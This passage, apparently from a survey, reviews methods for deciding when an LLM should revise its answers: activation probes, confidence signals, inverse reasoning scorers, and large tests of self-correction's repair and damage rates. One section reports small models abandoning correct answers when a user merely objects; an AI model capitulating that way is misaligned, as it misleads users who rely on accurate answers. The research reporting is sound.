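These savings depend on the model answering immediately. If a reasoning model writes several hundred tokens before it answers "True" or "False", the scoring call uses about as much compute as a revision.

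## LiLaVe: a small trained scorer that decides when to revise

Asking a model about its own answer takes an extra call, and the reply misses many of the model's errors. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's activations contained information missing from its visible output. A verification layer can use that information through a small classifier trained to turn activations into a belief score. LiLaVe, the system in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (2025), does this for mathematics problems and uses the score to decide which problems get more computation.

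### Training the scorer

The builder gives the base model problems with known answers, records its activations as it solves them, and marks each solution right or wrong. The classifier then learns to predict the mark from the activations. On a new problem, the classifier's output is the belief score. Scoring adds almost no computation because it reuses the base model's activations and doesn't need a second language model.

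The simplest classifier, which most of the studies below use, is logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)).

Here h is the list of activations, often several thousand numbers, and w holds one learned weight for each. The constant b shifts all the scores up or down.

Unlike the true/false question, this design needs labeled answers and access to the model's activations, which commercial services rarely give their customers. Labels are easy to get in mathematics, where a program can compare a final answer with the key, and in programming, where tests can check the code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, trained their probes on 512 working programs and 512 faulty ones, and labeling that many legal opinions would cost far more.

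### Which layers and tokens carry the signal

Earlier classifiers of this kind judged single statements. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network on a language model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. With OPT-6.7b, a 32-layer model from Meta, accuracy averaged 71.0% using layer 20, 65.2% using layer 16 and 64.5% using the last layer. Prompting the same model with a few labeled examples gave 54%, barely above chance. Llama 2 7B did better, averaging 83% at its best layer.

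Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the last layer does worse because it mostly serves to choose the next token. They also explain how a model could write a sentence that its own activations mark as false. For example, once a model has written "Pluto is the smallest", it is hard to finish the sentence truthfully. GPT-4 continued it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong. The error appears only once the sentence is complete, so a score taken at the end can catch it.

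Later work also found the signal in the middle of the network and near the end of the answer. In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and Hong (2025) separately tested each attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens. They picked the most informative heads, which were mostly in the middle layers, and trained one linear classifier on those heads' activations at the final token. The table gives the AUROC of this scorer and four alternatives for Llama 2 13B.

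| Source of the score | WikiQA | TruthfulQA | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected attention heads | 0.934 | 0.907 | 0.937 | 0.891 |
| Last layer only | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.885 |
| Likelihood of the answer | 0.678 | 0.480 | 0.949 | 0.873 |
| True/false question | 0.747 | 0.51 | 0.848 | 0.422 |
| Stated confidence | 0.640 | 0.570 | 0.784 | 0.604 |

The trained scorers did much better than the likelihood of the answer, which needs no training, on WikiQA and TruthfulQA. They barely beat it on CommonsenseQA, and the likelihood did best on SciQ. These figures probably overstate performance in a checking layer, because the scorers judged a right and a wrong answer supplied for each question. Gemma's results showed that a model's own mistakes are harder to detect than mistakes in answers it didn't write.

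### Spending more only on doubtful answers

Four strategies use LiLaVe's score, and two of them use it to decide whether to keep the model's first answer. In conditional majority voting, the base model answers once, and the layer returns that answer if its score is high. Otherwise, the layer samples more answers and takes a vote. Conditional self-correction begins the same way but asks the model to revise the low-scoring answer.

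If the gate flags 16% of problems and each of those gets nine more samples, the average is 1 + 0.16 × 9, or 2.44 solutions per problem instead of 10. Accuracy changes little if a vote would have kept the unflagged answers anyway. A right answer that gets flagged is also fairly safe, because if the model usually solves a problem, the vote will usually give the right answer.

Revision is riskier. In the LiLaVe experiments, asking for a revision every time lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points. The damage rate must have been at least that high, because only right answers that turn wrong can lower accuracy. The gate therefore has to protect accuracy as well as save computation.

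Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 problems right, and revision repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 25% of right ones (these numbers are invented). Revising everything repairs 40 answers and spoils 200, so accuracy falls from 80% to 64%. A gate that flags 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones sends 160 for revision. Revision then repairs 24 and spoils 10, which raises accuracy to 81.4% with an average of 1.16 solutions per problem instead of 2. With the gate in the first section's example, which flagged 15% of right answers, revision would spoil 30 and leave the model slightly worse off than no revision at all. The better gate has an AUROC of about 0.91, compared with about 0.82 for the earlier one, if the scores follow bell curves.

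A trained scorer can make a harmful reviser mildly useful, but only if the scorer is very good. On the same 160 problems, using the score for voting would often work better.

### Stepping in before the answer is finished

LiLaVe scores a solution only after it is complete. By then, an early mistake may have affected everything after it, so other methods intervene while the model is still writing.

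Chen, Hu and Hong score each reasoning step. The model proposes several versions of the next step, and the layer keeps the one with the best weighted average of belief score and likelihood. If that version scores below 0.5, the model reconsiders it under a prompt that doesn't include a statement that the step is wrong. With Llama 2 7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 49.6% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 52.7% for self-consistency and 53.3% for choosing steps by score. Adding the corrections raised the average only to 53.7%. They raised accuracy by up to one percentage point on three benchmarks, left it unchanged on one and lowered it slightly on the other.

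The scorer's training data may limit which errors it can catch. The wrong steps came from GPT-4o, which was told to plant errors, and the errors that models make unprompted may look different.

Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reflective Confidence*, use no trained scorer. They measure how sharply the model's probabilities concentrate on its top choices for each token, then average this over a sliding window of recent tokens. (Their printed formula lacks a minus sign, so it gives the highest confidence when the top choices are equally likely.) When the average drops below a threshold, generation pauses and the model receives the problem and its unfinished reasoning. It writes a reflection on what may have gone wrong, then continues from there.

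To set its threshold, the layer records the lowest confidence in each warm-up solution and takes the 10th percentile of those values, which is the second-lowest when there are 16 solutions. The threshold marks unusually low confidence for this model, whereas the 0.5 in the step-scoring method is meant as a probability of being right.

Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition. DeepConf, one of the methods they compared, uses the same kind of signal to abandon doubtful attempts.

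| Method | Accuracy, 2 attempts | Tokens (millions) | Accuracy, 32 attempts | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 63.3% | 0.87 | 70.0% | 16.7 |
| DeepConf | 70.0% | 0.86 | 73.3% | 15.6 |
| Reflective Confidence | 80.0% | 0.89 | 83.3% | 18.0 |

At 32 attempts, reflection scored 13 points higher than self-consistency with 8% more tokens, but that gain is only four problems because the competition has 30. A control that went back one sentence and tried again without reflection scored 76.7%, solving two fewer problems than reflection.

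When the layer interrupted an attempt, the final answer was right 65.8% of the time with reflection and 35.4% of the time with the plain restart. Some of these attempts would have reached the right answer anyway, so the percentages don't measure how often the layer fixed a wrong attempt. Letting the same attempts finish uninterrupted would have shown how many reflection corrected and how many it made wrong, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this.

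### Scoring the reasoning backward from the answer

A solver writes its reasoning first and its answer second. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a model to go the other way, from the problem and the answer to the reasoning. Such a model can also score a finished solution. It reads the problem, the proposed answer and the solver's reasoning, and the score is

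score = average log probability of each reasoning token, given the problem, the answer and the earlier reasoning.

This takes a single pass because the model only processes existing text. The backward check by Weng and colleagues tests a similar relationship but requires generating dozens of new solutions.

Training on correct solutions alone failed, because the inverse model learned to ignore the answer, which is short compared with the reasoning. Korman therefore added a penalty based on right and wrong solutions to the same problem:

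penalty = max(1 − (average score of right solutions − average score of wrong ones), 0).

If right solutions average −0.4 and wrong ones average −0.9, the gap is 0.5 and the penalty is also 0.5. The penalty falls to zero once the gap reaches 1. Like LiLaVe, this scorer depends on labeled answers, because the penalty compares right solutions with wrong ones.

Korman sampled 32 solutions per problem from Qwen3-0.6B, already trained on each task, and used the scorer to choose one. The results cover only problems where the 32 included both right and wrong solutions. The inverse model is an adapted copy of the Qwen solver. One of the tasks, Countdown, is to combine four numbers to reach a target.

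| Rule for choosing | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Highest inverse score | 96.9% | 76.5% |
| Most frequent answer | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Solver's own likelihood | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Random | 56.1% | 63.8% |

The Countdown result is impressive but of little practical use, since a calculator can check whether an expression reaches its target. On GSM8K's word problems, the difference between the inverse score and voting is within the noise because two larger effects nearly cancel out. On the 141 problems where right answers were in the minority, the inverse score chose correctly 38.3% of the time and voting 19.3%. On the other 331, the inverse score was right 92.7% of the time and voting 99.7%. Compared with voting, the inverse score got about 27 more problems right in the first group and about 23 fewer in the second.

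Its clearer advantage is that it can stop early, because the inverse score can accept the first answer while a vote needs several. At about two samples per GSM8K problem, stopping at the first high-scoring answer gave 74.7% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for a vote that stops once one answer is far enough ahead. By about four samples, the gap had shrunk to 0.6 points.

### Simpler signals can do as well

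A probe that predicts correctness may be using information already available in the model's output scores. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes to all 1,200. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, while the difference between the model's log-scores for "YES" and "NO" gave an AUROC of 0.887. This difference ranked the conclusions well, and moving the threshold for a "YES" answer raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using activations. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's lead in AUROC was less than 0.01.

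When models wrote free answers instead of verdicts, ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes on new data. Length is an obvious candidate, since long solutions tend to belong to hard problems. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a rule based on length beat two kinds of probe in all 20 runs. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), Roy, Misra and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA and measured an AUROC of 0.671 for probes and 0.752 for the likelihood of the answer. Their probes read only the first few tokens of each response, so this is a harsher test than LiLaVe's. Still, a builder should try length and answer likelihood before collecting labels.

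### New subjects

A scorer also has to work on questions unlike its training data. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six, using Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Probes for general-knowledge questions worked on one another's datasets, but those for biology and mathematics did not work on other subjects. The probes' learned weights mostly pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and training on six datasets at once still gave much worse results on the seventh.

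*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a single probe can work well on every domain if its training data covers them all. The two findings are compatible, because working on subjects covered in training is different from generalizing to one that was left out. Probes can transfer well within mathematics. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), probes trained on grade-school problems worked almost as well on olympiad problems as probes trained on olympiad problems. Transfer also depends on the base model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama model's probes kept 81% of their advantage over the simplest baseline on new datasets, while those for Gemma and Qwen lost all of it.

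Campos and colleagues compared probes with the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether its program is correct. The scores below are AUROCs for predicting whether the program passes its tests. LiveCodeBench has programming puzzles, and BigCodeBench has practical tasks.

| Test | Qwen3-Coder-30B: probe | Qwen3-Coder-30B: "Yes" | gpt-oss-20b: probe | gpt-oss-20b: "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
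| Same programming language | 0.878 | 0.759 | 0.859 | 0.696 |
| New programming language | 0.790 | 0.755 | 0.693 | 0.691 |
| LiveCodeBench, as in training | 0.844 | 0.815 | 0.793 | 0.723 |
| BigCodeBench, after training on LiveCodeBench | 0.656 | 0.650 | 0.575 | 0.648 |

The probe's lead shrinks or vanishes in every case, and gpt-oss-20b's probe falls behind on the new benchmark. Much of the remaining signal reflects which problems are hard. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, no method scored above 0.64 in a new language. A signal about difficulty is enough to decide which problems get more samples, but it gives little help in choosing between an answer and its revision.

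Information about which errors a model can fix transfers worst between datasets. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's answers to TriviaQA and to MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A probe trained on MNLI could predict which TriviaQA answers the model would endorse (0.934), but a probe trained on TriviaQA could not do the same for MNLI (0.587). Probes trained to predict whether a changed wrong answer would now be right transferred at chance level in both directions (0.477 and 0.547).

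### New base models

Replacing the base model normally means retraining the scorer, because activations in two models have different meanings and often different numbers of entries. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids this by describing each problem through its similarity to 300 fixed examples, measured as the angles between its activations and theirs. Each model processes the fixed examples once, and a probe trained on one model's angles can then work on another's.

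They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B by predicting, after 128 tokens, whether a mathematics solution would be correct. Probes trained on the same model had an average AUROC of 0.818, and transferred probes averaged 0.780. When predicting the correct option in multiple-choice questions, transfer barely lowered the AUROC on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but lowered it from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA. Labels from the old model can therefore save work, but the builder still needs some from the new model to check whether the transfer worked.

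Another option is to train a language model to judge the answers of many other models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that such a scorer predicts other models' correctness as well as its own, and better than scorers trained only to judge themselves. The scorer needs no access to the base model's activations, but every score requires running a full language model, which LiLaVe was designed to avoid.

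## A 29-model test of when revision repairs answers and when it damages them

Revising every answer made accuracy much worse in the LiLaVe experiments, but several papers from 2023 had reported large gains from the same kind of revision. In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 criticize and rewrite their own answers for up to four rounds, and reported an average gain of about 20 points across seven tasks. *Reflexion* (2023) reported a gain of 20% on HotpotQA. *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023) introduced a prompt that tells the model to find problems with its answer and then improve it.

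Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) retested the methods from *Reflexion* and *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*. The gains disappeared when the methods no longer had access to the correct answers.

The dispute is narrower than that title suggests. Self-Refine gained most on tasks such as writing dialogue and acronyms, where judges pick the version they prefer. On grade-school arithmetic, the three models it tested gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points because they rarely detected their mistakes. For 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

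### Gains that came from the answer key

In the experiments that Huang and colleagues reran, a program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the revisions as soon as the answer was right. The model therefore never revised a right answer, so the damage rate was zero by design. Huang and colleagues ran the same procedure with and without the key, for at most two rounds. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. All figures are percentages.

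| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised with the key | Without it, one round | Without it, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Random guessing would explain most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA, where its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Each question has five options. If a program received only a signal that its last answer was wrong, and then picked at random among the options it hadn't tried, it would find the right one within two rounds half the time. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

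Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, work out what happens over many rounds. If the repair and damage rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches

repair rate / (repair rate + damage rate),

wherever it started. With an answer key the damage rate is 0, so the limit is 100% for any model that ever repairs anything. For a real case, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured a repair rate of 44.9% and a damage rate of 8.3% for Llama3-8B on GSM8K, where it got 71.0% right at first. One round of revision raised that to 78.1%, and at these rates further rounds would level off at 84.4%. The same model with an answer key would reach 84.0% after one round and 91.2% after two.

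The limit is also a break-even point, because revision raises the accuracy of models that start below it and lowers the accuracy of those that start above it. This is the accuracy identity from the first section, without a gate.

Huang and colleagues found another source of inflated gains in a Self-Refine task that involves writing a text with 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly require the text to include all of them, but the feedback did. With this setup, Self-Refine raised the share of words ChatGPT included from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues added "ALL" to the first prompt, the first attempt included 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

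Their examples from GPT-3.5 show that the same instruction can repair one answer and damage another. One problem says that Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests a second time and answered $18. Told to review its answer and find problems with it, the model spotted the double counting and gave the right answer, $24. In the other example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that Terry spends $75 on yogurt in 30 days. The same instruction, which implies that the answer has problems, led it to change that answer to a wrong one.

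### Twenty-nine models and three benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested most models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on only 200 questions per benchmark. In 2026, Zhang ran a much broader test, which covered 29 open-weight models of up to 123 billion parameters and included no commercial ones. Each model answered a question, then received the question, its answer and an instruction to reconsider, but no outside help.

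The benchmarks are BoolQ (3,270 yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (1,319 arithmetic problems) and Corr2Cause (2,246 questions on whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations). A few combinations of model and benchmark are missing, which leaves 82.

| Benchmark | Combinations | Accuracy fell in | Largest loss (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 60.9 (Devstral-2-123B) | 1.7 (Olmo-3.1-32B) |
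| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 12.1 (Gemma-3-12B) | 25.5 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 41.2 (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) | 27.6 (Qwen3-Coder-30B) |

Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations. On BoolQ, 12 of the 20 losses were smaller than one point, so revision there usually wasted a call rather than doing serious damage. The task mattered as much as the model. All five reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.6 to 6.5 points on GSM8K and lost 0.1 to 3.0 points on BoolQ.

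Zhang also counts the answers with each of the four possible histories.

| Model and benchmark | Stayed right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Stayed wrong | Repair rate | Damage rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 186 | 44 | 381 | 708 | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 1,005 | 44 | 130 | 140 | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
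| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 2,767 | 40 | 96 | 367 | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |

Llama-3.1-8B initially got 230 of the 1,319 arithmetic problems right. Revision spoiled 44 of those answers (19.1%) and repaired 381 of the 1,089 wrong ones (35.0%), for a net gain of 337 problems, or about 25.5% of the total. The change in accuracy reflects only the net gain, so it doesn't show how many right answers revision spoiled.

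Llama-3.1-70B had the same repair rate on BoolQ and a much lower damage rate, but it lost accuracy because it started with 89.3% right, above its break-even point of 86.6%. Llama-3.1-8B had a lower break-even point on GSM8K, 64.7%, but started at only 17.4%.

That starting score is suspiciously low. With a plain prompt, Tie and colleagues measured 81.6% for Llama-3.1-8B on about 100 questions from the same benchmark. Many other models in Zhang's test also started far below their usual level on GSM8K, so some of the repairs may come from first answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Chen and colleagues measure this confound directly.

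Other details of the set-up, which differ between models, also affect the counts. On GSM8K, OLMo-3-7B had to reply either "KEEP" or "CHANGE", and the procedure kept the old answer when the model gave no clear verdict, which happened 432 times. Accuracy didn't change, but that reflects the rule more than the model. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had a limit of 1,024 tokens for its reasoning and reached it on 650 of the 1,319 problems before giving its first answer. On those problems, the second pass partly just gave the model more time to finish its work.

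The gains on Corr2Cause need the most caution. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B all scored exactly 84.77% with their first answers. Three different models are unlikely to match to the second decimal unless each gave the same answer, presumably "no", to every question. In that case, always answering "no" scores 84.77%, and none of the models scored above 85.3% before or after revision. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, the largest gain in the study, but still ended below the score for always answering "no". Revision may only have made it answer "no" more often.

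### The wording of the instruction

Zhang tested five instructions on BoolQ with 11 models, holding each model's first answers fixed. The neutral instruction told the model to double-check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pushed the model more strongly to keep its answer, and two pushed it to switch if its reasoning had any plausible weakness.

Average accuracy fell with all five instructions, but least with the neutral wording. The more forceful instructions to switch increased the losses more than the repairs. Zhang plots these results without error bars, so small differences between the instructions may be noise.

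In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting self-correction into two abilities. Confidence is the share of right answers the model keeps (1 minus the damage rate), and critique is the share of wrong answers it corrects (the repair rate). In their test of Llama3-8B, the baseline instruction asks the question again. The rates below are averages over GSM8K, BoolQ and MMLU, and the accuracies for the last two instructions are derived from the rates on each benchmark.

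| Instruction | Repair rate | Damage rate | GSM8K accuracy | BoolQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | – | – | 71.0% | 62.3% |
| Ask again | 29.3% | 9.1% | 78.1% | 64.8% |
| Encourage confidence | 14.6% | 3.8% | 75.9% | 63.2% |
| Encourage criticism | 48.7% | 32.2% | 69.1% | 57.5% |

Prompts that encouraged criticism led models to repair far more wrong answers but still lowered accuracy. Prompts that encouraged confidence protected both right and wrong answers. A prompt mostly changes how willing a model is to switch answers, and does little to help it tell which answers need changing. Worked examples in the prompt had the same effect. When more of them showed a model keeping a right answer, Llama3-8B corrected fewer errors.

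The wording may also explain why studies of the same model disagree. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo the GSM8K questions again, its accuracy rose from 81.3% to 84.0%. Huang and colleagues told it to find problems with its answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. They also tried three wordings with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. After one round, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0%, depending on the wording.

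Models also differ in how readily they switch answers. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B kept 99.9% of its right answers but corrected only 7.5% of its wrong ones, so revision changed little. Llama3-70B kept 97.3% and corrected 48.1%. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, which Yang and colleagues attribute to similar training data. They could improve both keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones only by training the model on a mix of right and wrong first answers, together with the correct final answer. A builder still needs to check accuracy after such training, because *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models trained to correct themselves do so often and still score worse.

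A user who merely objects to an answer gives the model even less to go on. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B responded to such objections by changing 42% and 43% of their right answers to wrong ones, but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong answers. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that this imbalance shrinks with size, and that the two rates are about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Equal rates still lower accuracy for any model that is right more than half the time.

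### Never revising, always revising and gating

If no wording makes a model good at choosing which answers to change, a separate gate might make that choice. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict from the first answer whether revision would help or harm. The classifiers use signs such as token probabilities, answer length and whether the program could read the answer.

| Model and benchmark | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
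|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate worked best for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, where it turned an 8.5-point drop into a 5.2-point gain. It let through 276 repairs and 106 losses, and saved 71% of the tokens needed to revise every answer.

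For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the improvement came from revision. The gate blocked 20 of the 44 losses but also 12 of the 381 repairs, for a net gain of 8 problems out of 1,319, or 0.6 percentage points.

On Corr2Cause, gating lowered accuracy compared with always revising. With the distilled DeepSeek model, the gate prevented 17 losses but also blocked 163 repairs. These counts, like those for Llama-3.1-8B, assume that Zhang's separate summaries cover the same questions, which the accuracies support but don't prove. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the gated system stayed at its starting accuracy and missed the entire 27.6-point gain from always revising, though it is unclear how much that gain means on this benchmark.

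Over the whole study, the gate helped most on BoolQ, where revision tended to do harm. It beat both simple policies in 19 of 25 combinations there, compared with 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Zhang also recorded a choice of policy for each combination: keep the first answers, revise them all or use the gate. In 10 of the 82 combinations, the chosen policy still scored below the first answers.

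Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. The surviving records don't establish, for every model, that the test questions were separate from those used to build the gate and set its threshold. If they overlapped, the gate would look better than it is. The gains on BoolQ are therefore a reason to try a gate, but they don't reliably predict how well it will work. This problem doesn't affect the counts of repairs and losses, which don't depend on the gate.

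### Studies that report gains

Tie and colleagues, whose benchmark CorrectBench supplied some of the results for Chain-of-Verification and RARR, are much more positive about self-correction. In their tests, Self-Refine raised average accuracy by 4.7 points on HotpotQA, 5.3 on GSM8K and 6.7 on competition mathematics. The simpler prompt to find problems and improve the answer did worse. It changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points on four of the seven benchmarks, lowered it by 3.7 on CommonSenseQA and 5.3 on programming, and raised it by 5.9 on algebra word problems. A version of Reflexion with no outside tools lowered accuracy by over 10 points on five of the six benchmarks tested.

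They also measured repair and damage rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult benchmarks. Chain-of-Verification repaired 40.8% of the wrong answers and damaged 7.5% of the right ones, but the net gain depends on the starting accuracy. On HotpotQA, Claude started at 88.3%, and the repair and damage rates were 52.1% and 6.7%, so the expected gain is only 0.2 points. The same calculation gives 0.2 points for the algebra problems and nearly 19 for GPQA, where Claude started at 32.3%.

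CorrectBench does not compare revision with a vote that uses the same number of tokens. On competition mathematics, Chain-of-Verification used 2,019 tokens per problem and got 75.0% right, while a plain attempt used 791 tokens and got 68.5%. A vote over two or three plain attempts might have closed some of that gap.

Whether revision helps also depends on how easily the model can check an answer. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concludes that self-correction works when reliable feedback comes from outside the model. On some tasks, the model can produce feedback that is nearly as reliable by itself. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models 234 satisfiability problems. In these problems, finding true-or-false values that meet every condition on a list is hard, but checking them only requires going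 down the list.

| Model | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% |

No model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems. The gains were large, and these models are much newer than the ones Huang and colleagues used.

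The pattern also held across the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning problems. Revision raised average accuracy by 16.2 points on logic grid puzzles and 13.4 on puzzles about who is lying, but lowered it by 3.4 on spotting sarcasm and 4.3 on recommending films. Two language models rated how easy each task's answers are to verify, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision. This evidence is only suggestive because the ratings came from models.

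Other gains are weaker evidence that revision corrects errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 22 of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Revision made 17 of those 22 answers wrong and 22 of the others right. Accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but the damage rate was 77%. The model seems to have replaced one set of guesses with another.

Stav and colleagues also told the models to answer the open-ended BIG-Bench questions with only a short string or number, then had them write a critique before revising. This resembles the weak first prompt that Huang and colleagues criticized, because the critique let the models reason in a way the first prompt had discouraged. Without a control that uses the same number of tokens on a longer first attempt, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from looking at the earlier answer.

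### Whether stronger models make errors they can't fix

A better model makes fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to repair. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected wrong answers from three models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and asked each model to verify and correct its own.

| Model | First-answer accuracy | Errors | Errors it recognized | Errors it repaired |
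|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |

The most accurate model repaired the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. The proposed explanation is that strong models rarely make calculation errors, so their remaining errors come from misreading the problem or choosing the wrong approach. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's, although the models classified their own errors and may have done so inaccurately.

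The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. DeepSeek repaired 5 of its 30 errors, so its true repair rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both weaker models. There are also exceptions in other studies. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Llama3-70B repaired a slightly larger share of its GSM8K errors than Llama3-8B did (48.1% against 44.9%). Gemini 3 Pro repaired all of its few errors on the satisfiability problems.

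Li's results show that recognizing an error and fixing it are separate problems. Claude 3 Haiku recognized only a tenth of its errors when asked for a verdict, yet it repaired over a quarter of them when asked to check and correct its work. It may have solved some problems from scratch without noticing the mistake. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) argues that models can fix an error once they know where it is. In Li's test the models had to locate the error themselves, and using those locations as hints lowered the repair rate for GPT-3.5 and Claude, while DeepSeek repaired three more errors with hints than without.

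Models trained to reason at length already revise their answers as they go, and they can abandon a correct one before any added layer checks it. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 cases in which R1-32B lost a correct answer to a competition problem when given more tokens. In 54 of them, the model had explicitly reconsidered and abandoned the correct answer. On one counting problem, it found the correct total, 220, within 4,000 tokens. Given 8,000, it tried to correct a supposed overcount and answered 198.

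Li sent only wrong answers for revision, so the damage rates of the three models are unknown. GPT-3.5 repaired 67.9% of its errors within three rounds, but this result also looks better because the answer key had already removed every answer that revision could spoil. Whether revision helps DeepSeek overall depends on its damage rate. Its five repairs would add one point to an accuracy of 94%, but spoiling just five of the 470 answers that were already right would cancel that gain.

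## The Calibration Floor study: answer formatting mistaken for better reasoning

In some of the repairs that Zhang counted, the scoring program may have been unable to read the first answer. Chen and colleagues found that this problem accounted for most of the large apparent gains from revision in their tests.

### When the program can't find the answer

A model replies in free text, so a program has to find the final answer before comparing it with the answer key. The program usually looks for a fixed pattern, such as a number after four hash marks. If it finds no match, it normally marks the question wrong.

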